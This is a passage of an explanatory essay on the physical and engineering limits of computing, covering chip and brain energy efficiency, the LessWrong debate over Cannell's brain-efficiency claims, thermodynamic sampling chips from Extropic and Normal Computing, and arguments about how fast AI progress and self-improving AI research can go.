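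Voltage is one of the biggest uncertainties because the energy lost in wires depends on its square. In theory, a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts. But at that voltage, the transistor's "on" current is only about four times its "off" current, and Ho and colleagues think the error correction this would require would cancel the savings.

At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a 16-bit operation would still use more than a million times the Landauer limit for one bit. The practical ceiling on efficiency is therefore much nearer than the thermodynamic one, and it comes from charged wires and complicated circuits. This ceiling applies only to the present kind of chip. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits, analog computing, optical connections and designs that process data where they are stored, and their ceiling also doesn't cover chips that use thermal noise to compute.

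In 2023, computing hardware cost far more than the energy needed to run it. An H100 cost about $30,000 that August, while running one at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A ceiling on energy efficiency would therefore start to limit how cheap computation can become only once hardware was much cheaper.

### The same sum for a brain

Takahashi and Hayashi put the human brain's power use at about 20 watts. If its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, handle 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, each signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. The H100 uses 3.5 to 35 times as much energy per operation as the brain uses per signal.

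The comparison is rough because a synaptic event isn't equivalent to a 16-bit multiplication. It may correspond to several simple operations, or to much less than one. Some of the brain's 20 watts also goes to keeping its cells alive. On the other hand, a synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch that number from far away.

Two physicists interviewed by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, thought the brain was far from the Landauer limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert said that a neuron uses very complicated physical machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, although the cell's machinery for making proteins is very efficient. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel said that the nerves that signal a leg to kick, for example, use far more energy than the message requires, partly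 because such a large system needs redundancy.

### Cannell's case against a sudden leap

Jacob Cannell reached a very different conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong. He was interested in what happens after AI matches the brain. If the brain is a million times less efficient than a computer could be, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed, hardware could still improve a million-fold after that. AI that designed better hardware might make these gains very quickly, a scenario called a hard takeoff. But if the brain is already near the practical limits, engineers will have made most of the possible gains by the time they match it, and progress after that should be slower.

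Cannell said that a reliable bit needs between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt, or about 6 to 60 times the Landauer limit. He modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and assumed that a signal uses at least that much energy per tile. This gives between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹³ joules per bit per millimetre, which is about what real chips use. For the total length of the brain's wiring, carrying an average of 10 bits a second, the minimum is 0.1 to 1 watt.

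Cannell also estimated the minimum power for synapses, treating each one as an analog multiplier that adds up charged particles. Random variation in the number of particles grows with its square root, so telling apart 256 levels (8 bits) takes tens of thousands of them, and he used 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, the minimum is again roughly 0.1 to 1 watt. He took the brain's actual power as 10 watts and concluded that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limits for its size.

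He also argued that the brain is slow because running faster would take more energy. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so a brain built on the same principles but running a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. By his estimate, a single graphics chip of 2021 had enough arithmetic power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. A thousand chips could hold the network, but they would run a thousand copies at human speed, not one copy a thousand times faster.

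Cannell still expected AI to have a large effect. He thought that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a thousand such agents in about a month for a million dollars, and that later efficiency gains might let the world's power supply run a trillion. In a later discussion, he said he expected mostly smooth but "crazy transformative" progress.

### Wires, coolants and reversible machines

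The replies weakened the model of wires most. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes an objection from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. If each tile held a separate bit that had to be overwritten with its neighbour's, every tile would have to dissipate at least Landauer's minimum energy. But when a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so there is nothing to erase.

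Another contestant worked out a counterexample from the specifications of a real 100-metre coaxial cable. If one watt of signal goes in, 0.094 watts come out and 0.906 watts become heat. Given thermal noise, the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum.

In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell defended the tile model by showing that it predicts the capacitance of an ordinary wire almost exactly, which he thought could hardly be a coincidence. But a cost that came from Landauer's principle would fall in proportion to the temperature, whereas a wire's capacitance depends on its shape and insulation and would barely change if the wire were cooled to near absolute zero.

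The coaxial cable shows that thermodynamics doesn't set the minimum Cannell claimed, but it is far too thick to fit on a chip, so it isn't evidence that on-chip wires could become a hundred times better. Ho and colleagues allow at most a tenfold reduction in capacitance, plus further savings from shorter wires and lower voltages. The two sides are fairly close on graphics chips as a whole. Cannell put those of 2021 within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits, which overlaps with the range Ho and colleagues found for the H100.

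Commenters also found a problem with Cannell's argument about size. He calculated that if the brain were ten times narrower and gave off the same heat, its surface would reach about 1,180 kelvin. This assumes that the brain could lose heat only by radiation, but one commenter pointed out that a coolant can carry heat from a small processor to a large radiator. Another calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts. Engineers can install such a cooling system in a data centre, though an animal couldn't easily evolve one.

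Reversible computing is a bigger exception. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* illustrates this with a full hard drive drifting through space. Superconducting wires lose almost no energy, and some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) is an interview with a specialist in reversible computers at Sandia National Laboratories.

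Cannell answered that his claim had always been about conventional, irreversible computers, and that hardly anyone was working on reversible ones. He agreed that he should have stated this restriction every time. The brain uses millions of times the Landauer limit for each synaptic event, so the claim is false for computers in general. Restricted to conventional computers, it is a claim about engineering that later inventions could overturn.

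### Efficiency and ability

Even if Cannell is right about the brain's energy use, that doesn't rule out AI leaping ahead. A chimpanzee's brain has much the same kind of cells as a human's, and the same limits on its wires and synapses. If energy efficiency determined ability, chimpanzees would be about as capable as people. Several commenters made similar points. One compared ordinary people with the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain presumably didn't need much more power than theirs.

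Others questioned whether the brain's algorithms are the best available. Neurons are slow, so an animal that has to recognise something within a second can use only a hundred or so steps in a row. Evolution therefore could not have produced a method that needs a thousand consecutive steps, even one that took far less work in total. Cannell replied that parallel methods usually save energy because they keep data close to where the machine uses them. He also noted that artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the brain's early visual areas. This is decent evidence about vision but weaker for mathematics or planning, which evolution had much less time to improve. He acknowledged that his argument about software was "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

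AI also doesn't need to match the brain's efficiency to be useful. An agent that drew a kilowatt, 50 times the power of a brain, would use about $880 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than a worker's salary in a rich country. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculated that if each agent needed 20 kilowatts, all the world's electricity could run only 250 million of them. That many expert workers, working around the clock, would still transform the economy.

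Cannell was arguing against a scenario in which an AI system rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable overnight on the hardware it already has. Critics replied that AI could also take over through more or better chips. Cannell's answer, that making those chips takes time and money, is his better point. Factories and supply chains do slow things down, but they would do so even if the brain were a million times less efficient.

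Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced the prize in 2023 because he couldn't judge Cannell's technical claims himself. The contest drew more than 100 comments. Four people won $150 each: Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr, and Ege Erdil, who also co-wrote the estimate for CMOS. Cannell paid part of the prize money. Gietelink Oldenziel chose the winners for technical arguments that he, as a layman, judged new and substantial, so the awards don't settle who was right. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but the contest left him much more sceptical. He now thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of the points about hardware trade-offs sensible. Byrnes wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he had never thought the disagreement about wires mattered directly for the danger from AI.

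### The room left in software

All these limits cap operations per second or per joule, but they don't determine how many operations a task needs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, separates the two by splitting progress into three factors. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplied and rounded down, these give a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues call this estimate conservative and cite higher ones, including a 2025 estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought.

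If the rates held for ten years, better hardware would contribute a factor of 58, more spending a factor of about 9,500, and better algorithms a factor of about 59,000. The ceiling for CMOS directly limits only the hardware factor. Even at that ceiling, developers could build more chips, as long as they could power them, and find algorithms that need fewer operations. Any task must require some minimum number of operations, but nobody has derived that minimum for intelligence in general, from thermodynamics or anything else.

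Genewein and colleagues nevertheless expect some kind of limit. They write that growth in finite systems usually slows long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows where the slowing would begin for AI research done by AI. They are sure that a superintelligence, a system more capable than large organisations of people, would not be omnipotent. For example, it might never be able to reverse ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots.

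## Computers that calculate with thermal noise

Thermodynamic computing is an attempt to calculate with thermal noise. Ordinary chips suppress this random motion to keep it from flipping bits, which is partly why they use far more energy per switch than the Landauer limit. In Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks*, the physicist Stephen Whitelam compares an ordinary computer to an ocean liner that uses a lot of energy to plough through the waves, and a thermodynamic computer to a surfer who rides them.

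Many AI programs need randomness because they have to draw samples. An image generator asked for a shoe, for example, draws one picture from a probability distribution over possible pictures. Ordinary chips imitate randomness with complicated circuits, which can take thousands of transistors, according to *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits* (2026). If a few noisy transistors can do the same job, programs that sample heavily could use much less energy.

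### From a flickering voltage to a picture

The best-known design comes from Extropic, whose founder, Guillaume Verdon, also co-founded e/acc and wrote its notes under the name Beff Jezos. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) described the design in October 2025. Verdon co-authored the paper, which has since appeared in *npj Unconventional Computing*.

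The basic part is a circuit of about ten transistors running at a very low voltage, where the current is noisy. Its output fluctuates randomly between a high and a low voltage, which stand for 1 and 0. An input voltage sets the probability of a 1, along an S-shaped curve. The output stops depending on the circuit's previous state after about 100 nanoseconds, so the circuit can supply about 10 million independent bits a second. Each bit takes about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Although this is some 120,000 times the Landauer limit, the circuit is efficient because it replaces a much larger one.

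Many of these circuits, connected so that each one's probability depends on its neighbours, form a Boltzmann machine. Every node x_i is either +1 or −1, and every arrangement of the nodes has an "energy".

E = −β (Σ J_ij x_i x_j + Σ h_i x_i).

The first sum counts each connected pair once. A positive J_ij lowers the energy when two nodes agree, h_i biases node i toward one value, and β sets the strength of both effects. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−E), so low-energy arrangements are the most common. This energy is a score in a mathematical model, not a measure of the electricity the chip uses. Training adjusts J and h until arrangements that resemble the training data have low energy.

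A grid of 4,900 nodes has 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ arrangements, too many to list. Gibbs sampling avoids the list by updating each node using only its neighbours:

P(x_i = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2β(Σ_j J_ij x_j + h_i)]).

Suppose β is 1, h_i is 0 and a node has three neighbours, each with J = 0.5. The node becomes +1 with probability 0.73 if two neighbours are +1 and one is −1, and with probability 0.95 if all three are +1. The formula has the same S shape as the circuit's response, so a few resistors can add up the neighbours' signals and feed the total to the circuit as its input voltage. The nodes form two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and no node is connected to another in its own group, so the chip can update a whole group at once. After enough rounds, each arrangement appears with the probability set by its energy.

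The chip can need a very large number of steps to sample a model properly. A model of photographs of dogs and aeroplanes has a low-energy valley for each, separated by a ridge of unlikely pictures. The chip rarely crosses a high ridge, like the bead in the Lyon experiment. Models that fit the data better usually have higher ridges, which makes them slower to sample.

Extropic's solution comes from diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the developers scramble images in stages, and a separate Boltzmann machine learns to undo each stage. To generate an image, the chip starts with random bits and holds them fixed while the first machine samples a slightly cleaner version. Each later machine then cleans up the previous one's output. Because each output must stay close to its input, no machine has to cross between distant low-energy regions.

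### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

Jelinčič and colleagues tested the design on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, which they reduced to pure black and white. They scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. They estimated that their chip could match models running on a graphics processing unit (GPU) while using about one ten-thousandth of the energy per image.

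The chip's side of the comparison is mostly one multiplication:

energy = machines in the chain × rounds × nodes × energy per node update.

An image takes about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules, given eight machines, 250 rounds, 4,900 nodes and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per update. A GPU that needed 10,000 times as much energy would use 2 × 10⁻⁴ joules. At the measured circuit's speed, the chip would take about 0.4 milliseconds per image.

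Jelinčič and colleagues built only the random-bit circuit. They measured its response curve and speed in the laboratory, and used the manufacturer's transistor models to simulate how it would vary from chip to chip. They used physical models to calculate how much energy the resistors, clock and wiring would use, and generated the images by simulating the chip on GPUs.

They accept that their figure is almost certainly too low for a complete device, though they expect the error to be less than a factor of ten. They estimated the energy use of their GPU, an Nvidia A100, by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by its rated efficiency at 32-bit precision. This understates the A100's energy use, which was up to four times higher when they measured it. But the newer H100 is rated at about 29 times as many operations per joule at 16-bit precision as the A100 at 32-bit, so a more recent GPU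 might close part of the gap if such a small model could make full use of it. The comparison also leaves out the energy used in training.

### What Extropic has built since

In October 2025 Extropic also revealed XTR-0, a desktop machine for experiments. It has an ordinary processor, a reprogrammable chip and two sockets for Extropic's test chips (Extropic, *Inside X0 and XTR-0*, 2025). Extropic reports in *From One to One Billion* (2026) that it has shipped dozens of these machines to early users. The company also released Torx, free software for writing programs out of random steps, and announced a much larger chip, Z1.

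Z1 has 269,568 random-bit circuits, each connected to 16 neighbours. Extropic says the chip samples at more than 50 megahertz and uses less than one watt. The company has sent the finished design for manufacture and plans to give early users access in 2027. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. Part of the money would pay for demonstrating the chip's performance on generative AI benchmarks, so the claimed 10,000-fold saving has not yet been tested on a full-scale chip.

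Extropic's published specifications give only a maximum power and a minimum speed for Z1, so they allow only a rough estimate of its energy use. If the chip draws a full watt and every circuit updates 50 million times a second, each update uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. This is 37 times the figure in the 2025 paper and would reduce the saving from 10,000-fold to about 270-fold. The real chip may use less energy per update. *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, in Communications of the ACM, puts the practical gains at about 100-fold for niche uses and up to 10,000-fold in specific instances, in a passage that quotes Verdon.

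### Normal Computing's prototypes

Normal Computing, a company started by former Google researchers, began with continuous voltages instead of random bits. Its circuit board, described in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Coles and colleagues, 2023), has eight cells, each made from a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. Adjustable capacitors link every cell to every other. The team used the board to draw samples from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and to invert matrices. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

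Thermal noise can be used to invert a matrix. Heat makes a weight on a spring jiggle, and doubling the spring's stiffness halves the variance of the weight's position, so the variance gives the inverse of the stiffness. For several linked circuit cells, a matrix A takes the place of the stiffness, and the covariances of the cells' voltages give A⁻¹ multiplied by a factor for the temperature. This method avoids the steps of the inversion but requires many readings, and making the answer ten times more accurate takes about 100 times as many.

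The board has eight cells, so the largest matrix it can handle in one go is eight by eight, which is trivial for a laptop. The experiment shows that the method works on a physical device, but not that it is faster or more efficient at useful sizes. In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Normal Computing, describe the energy advantage of thermodynamic computers as a hypothesis and analyse the tradeoffs between energy, time and accuracy.

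The company's first chip, CN101, is a digital chip that is made by standard methods and carries out random steps. Coles (2026), in *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, reports that one chip can generate handwritten digits. Six chips generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, with a pixel error of about 0.06 compared with ordinary arithmetic. Updating all the model's layers together took 62 times fewer cycles than running them in turn would have. This figure compares two ways of using the same chips, and doesn't compare them with a GPU or measure energy.

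ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, supports the work. Its *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) describes a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency as a target on the company's roadmap. The agency acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale.

Research outside the two companies is at a similar stage. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) models a device whose noisy motion would turn random states into images, with no neural network to guide it. The Molecular Foundry (2026), the laboratory where Whitelam works, reports that he and a colleague trained noisy networks to recognise 93 per cent of the handwritten digits in a standard test, compared with more than 99 per cent for ordinary neural networks.

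### Does cheap sampling mean cheap AI?

Even if Extropic's chip works exactly as predicted, the energy it saves depends on how much of an AI system's energy goes to sampling. If sampling uses half the energy, a chip that sampled with no energy at all would only halve the total. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each token, then randomly selects one of the possible tokens. Coles argues that this selection makes language models probabilistic, but he also says that moving the model's parameters out of memory uses most of the energy. Generating random numbers more efficiently would therefore hardly reduce the total.

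Developers could redesign the models so that sampling handles more of the computation. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) argues that the mathematics of diffusion models doesn't fix how computation is divided between the neural network and the sampling. Jelinčič and colleagues tried a hybrid for CIFAR-10, in which a small neural network translated between photographs and the binary patterns that their simulated chip could handle. The hybrid matched a conventional image generator whose neural network was about ten times larger. They estimate a roughly tenfold saving in total energy. More efficient sampling wouldn't save much more, because the hybrid would still have to run the smaller neural network.

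Jelinčič and colleagues also found that adding hidden nodes to the grid could make the images worse unless each node also had more connections, and that wider models needed more rounds of sampling. Short, local wires use little energy, but the patterns in real data may not be local. The researchers say it would be naive to expect such grids alone to model arbitrarily complex data.

Fetching one bit from another chip uses as much energy as 2,500 node updates, based on Ho and colleagues' figure for the transfer. A finished image in Extropic's own Fashion-MNIST benchmark has 784 bits, so sending it out once would add only about a fifth to the chip's energy use. But a hybrid that sent the image to a GPU and back at each of the eight steps would use three times as much energy for moving data as for sampling, before counting the GPU's own work.

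Precision is a more serious problem. The average of N fair random bits is typically off by 0.5/√N, so it takes about 64 samples to get within one part in 16 and about 16,000 to get within one part in 256. Each update of a node with 12 neighbours is equivalent to about 24 arithmetic operations. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per update, averaging 64 samples would use over 100 times less energy per operation than an H100, but averaging 16,000 would use about twice as much. Many neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers, so this doesn't rule the chips out. But an AI system will still need an ordinary processor for tasks that require exact results, such as adding up accounts or running code it has written.

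Extropic turned to language models in *Z1T* (2026), which presents a family of models similar to transformers, the design behind most chatbots. The models have 4-bit parameters and only four inputs per output. Z1 chips would do part of the calculation by averaging random bits, and reprogrammable digital chips would do the rest. The company estimates that this setup would need less than a hundredth of the energy that an H100 uses. It calls the work preliminary, and the figure is another prediction about hardware that customers can't yet use.

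Coles objects that users of chips built from random bits have to train new models to suit them. Normal Computing wants to run existing models, and its current focus is language models. It plans to do their heaviest calculations inside the memory, which would avoid moving the parameters. Engineers have long pursued that idea, and noise has been the main obstacle. Coles believes that thermodynamic methods can use the noise, but the small image models on CN101 don't test this.

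Extropic argues for new models on the grounds that today's AI developed around GPUs, which engineers originally designed for graphics, and that different hardware might have led researchers to more efficient methods. This is a good reason to explore alternatives, but it doesn't show that models built for noisy chips would be as capable as the ones they replace. Kerem Çamsarı, who co-founded another company in the field, describes a narrower goal than replacing the GPU. He says in UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* that the real question is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines in cost and speed on the tasks that suit it.

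If Verdon's chips succeed, they will show that engineers can draw useful samples with little energy, but they won't confirm the philosophy of e/acc, which is about where matter and civilisation are heading and what people should do about it. People who want AI to slow down could use the same chips, and the movement's ideas would be no less plausible if the chips failed.

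## Does physics set the speed of AI progress?

Physics may allow computers millions of times more efficient than today's, but we can't tell from that whether engineers will need ten years or a thousand to build them. Some people nevertheless use physics to argue about the rate of progress. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the difficulty of moving data will soon end the rapid gains. Verdon thinks AI research contains steps that no intelligence can skip. Others treat the statistical trends in AI performance almost as laws of nature.

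### The cost of moving data

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argues that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything a person can, forget that computation is physical. A processor has to bring data together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed for arithmetic much more than the time and energy needed to bring data from a distance. A large memory on a chip is therefore slower than a small one made with the same technology, because its data have farther to travel.

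This part of the argument is sound. In Stanford slides from 2026, the computer architect John Hennessy breaks down one core of an ordinary Intel processor, attributing only 21 per cent to arithmetic and 33 per cent to the core's nearby memory. AI chips do better when the task lets them use each number many times after fetching it. The H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, so it needs roughly 300 operations per byte to stay busy. A language model writing for a single user performs about two operations with each two-byte parameter, or one per byte, so the chip spends more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for data. If it serves 100 users at once, it can use each parameter 100 times per fetch and reach about a third of its capacity.

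Dettmers also claims that GPUs have almost no room left to improve. He says their performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later improvements came from features that engineers could add only once, such as faster memory and number formats of 16, 8 and then 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a multiplier about 16 times smaller, and the format can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. Better ways of connecting chips in a rack may run out in 2026 or 2027. In his view, better GPUs used to offset the rising cost of larger models. Without further gains, the cost grows exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

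The point about number formats is good, but the essay doesn't calculate how close chips are to any physical limit. Ho and colleagues did, and they found that chips using today's kind of transistor could become at most roughly 200 times more energy efficient at a fixed precision. Chips may not reach that limit soon or cheaply. Still, if the gains do stop in 2027, the reason will probably be engineering difficulty or money.

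Dettmers also argues from biology that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains, and that computers are close to the same boundary. But computers run on electricity, so a limit on digestion doesn't apply to them. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. In older forum comments, Dettmers made a narrower claim, that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation because it would overheat. That may be right, but a data centre can be much larger than a brain.

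### How much capacity is idle?

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' rated arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users often use less than 10 per cent. He also called current models a "lagging indicator", because developers had trained them on old chips and were only beginning to use clusters of 100,000 or more new ones.

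By Fu's figure for training, perfect use of every chip would yield at most a fivefold gain. Computation in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues, so that gain would equal about 14 months of growth at that pace. Some of the idle capacity can't be used, because chips are often idle while they wait for data, as Dettmers explains.

Better software can still get much more out of existing chips. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that programmers raised the output of an AMD chip running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second in 26 days. Each user's text also appeared about four times faster. The original software had not been tuned for that chip, so the result doesn't mean that a well-tuned system could gain another factor of 100. But it suggests that a chip's performance when a new model comes out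 is a poor guide to what the chip can do.

Dettmers suggested in 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, after which models would no longer improve in ways that matter. The results of 2026 make that hard to believe. Genewein and colleagues list several, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also cite an OpenAI report of nearly a thousand security holes that AI had found in the Linux operating system. This list doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from more hardware rather than from better methods or longer running times. It also doesn't refute the forecast about scaling, which extends to the end of 2027.

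Dettmers's own research is evidence that AI can progress through better methods. His *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a team of five, with 32 GPUs and later 96, developed a cheap way to train a programming agent. With a couple of GPU-days of training on a private codebase, a 32-billion-parameter model can match or beat its teacher model, at least on that code. This fits his warning that better research could make the giant data centres a liability, but it also shows that capabilities can improve without a larger supply of chips.

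Dettmers and Fu disagree less about present AI than the titles of their pieces suggest. On the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both said that AI agents were already very useful. Fu thought they had passed a threshold even in writing low-level GPU programs, which he regards as one of the hardest tests. The two still disagree, partly about how to define AGI. Dettmers requires AGI to do physical work as well, and he expects robots to improve slowly because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. A system that could do all of AI research but couldn't fold a shirt would not be AGI by his standard, though it could change the pace of progress enormously.

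### Can research be skipped?

In June 2026 Verdon claimed that AI research is "computationally irreducible" and that thermodynamics limits learning. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computationally irreducible" in the 1980s for processes whose outcome cannot be predicted much faster than by running them step by step. The orbit of one planet around one star is reducible, since a formula gives the planet's position a million years from now without calculating its positions in between.

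Wolfram's favourite example of an irreducible process is Rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. A cell becomes black at the next step if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, the centre cell goes black, black, white, black, black, and then continues with no apparent order. As far as anyone knows, finding its millionth colour requires working through about a million rows, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

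AI research does resemble this in some ways. Developers can't tell from a training program what the finished model will be able to do, and they often try several ideas before one works. If every improvement needs experiments, then even a very intelligent system can't design its successor by thought alone. This is a reasonable objection to the view that AI will become far more capable overnight.

But a process can be irreducible in detail and predictable overall. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, yet its pressure is easy to calculate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar case in AI. The company accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by extrapolating from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It couldn't forecast every ability this way, but the method saved a lot of experimenting, and a better researcher, human or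 AI, might find more such shortcuts.

Irreducibility also doesn't set a speed, because it fixes only the number of steps, and a faster machine gets through them sooner. A million rows of Rule 30 contain about 10¹² cells. A person colouring one cell a second would need more than 30,000 years, while a well-written program on a laptop can finish in under a minute. Many experiments can also run in parallel. If research is irreducible, it is irreducible for people too, so irreducibility gives no reason to think AI systems couldn't do research much faster than people.

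The thermodynamic half of Verdon's claim is true but far too weak to matter. Learning one bit at constant memory entropy releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, according to Goldt and Seifert's bound. For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, assuming every bit stores something learned, the minimum is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules, less than the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito. Training that takes 10²⁶ operations at the H100's rated efficiency uses about 7 × 10¹³ joules, or 1.5 × 10²¹ times the minimum.

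This bound leaves out the arithmetic, but even erasing both numbers after every operation would require only about an eight-millionth of the energy the H100 uses. Thermodynamics therefore does not make learning slow or expensive today. If anything limits the speed of AI research, it is the number of experiments researchers need and the computers available to run them.

### When research speeds up research

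AI systems already do some AI research, and better systems could do more of it. People disagree about whether this loop will keep accelerating, which depends on the returns to research. In a simple model, the efficiency of AI software, S, grows as R^r, where R is the total amount of research done so far. A larger r means that each doubling of R raises S by a larger factor. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles the research those chips can do in a given time, so R grows at a rate proportional to S.

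Suppose the first doubling of S takes 12 months. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months, and growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months. If r is 2, they take about 8.5 and 6 months, and in the model S becomes infinite after about 41 months. Genewein and colleagues call this last pattern hyperbolic growth. Some constraint would stop the growth before S became infinite, but a great deal could change first.

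The need for experiments weakens the loop. Suppose the rate of research grows as S^a, where a is less than 1 because better software adds thinking but no chips to run large experiments on. Each doubling then takes less time than the last only if a × r is greater than 1. If r is 1.5 and experiments are not a constraint (a = 1), the loop accelerates. If a is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes about 12 per cent longer than the one before. This is the defensible part of the claim about irreducibility, and it depends on the values of a and r, which have to be measured.

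Past progress doesn't settle those numbers. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year. If the relevant research effort doubled each year, r would be about 1.6. If it quadrupled, as the computation in the largest training runs did, r would be about 0.8. The estimate of r therefore depends partly on whether new ideas come mainly from people or from experiments, and both have grown together.

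Dettmers argues that the loop must fizzle because linear progress always needs exponential resources. He cites particle physics, where each new experiment costs more and reveals less. But whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured. If progress means the number of times efficiency has doubled, his rule holds in this model for every value of r, including those that lead to runaway growth. A self-improving system could meet the exponentially growing demand for research because its capacity for research would be growing too. If progress means efficiency itself, his rule does exclude runaway growth, but it conflicts with a decade in which efficiency tripled every year, because research effort grew far more slowly than the rule would require.

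### Are scaling laws physical laws?

The phrase "scaling law" comes from measurements of how AI models improve with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models and recorded the loss, which is a model's average surprise at the next token. When they chose the best model size for each amount of computation C, the loss followed

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

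where C₀ is about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

With one petaflop-day of computation, the formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. With a thousand petaflop-days, the loss is 1.88 nats, equivalent to choosing among six or seven. Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by 11 per cent, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

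Kaplan and colleagues compared such formulas to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas regardless of what its molecules are made of. They hoped that someone would find a theory that explains the formulas, as the motion of molecules explains the gas law. The comparison has some merit, since in both cases a simple formula describes a system with an enormous number of parts, and the details of a model's shape made little difference in their experiments.

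The constants in scaling laws, however, are much less universal than the gas constant R, which is the same for helium and nitrogen. They change when developers change their methods. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in computation mostly for a larger model, with only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that model size and data should each grow about 3.2-fold. They traced much of the difference to how the earlier team had adjusted its training settings. Their formula also adds a minimum loss, because some of human language is unpredictable however large the model.

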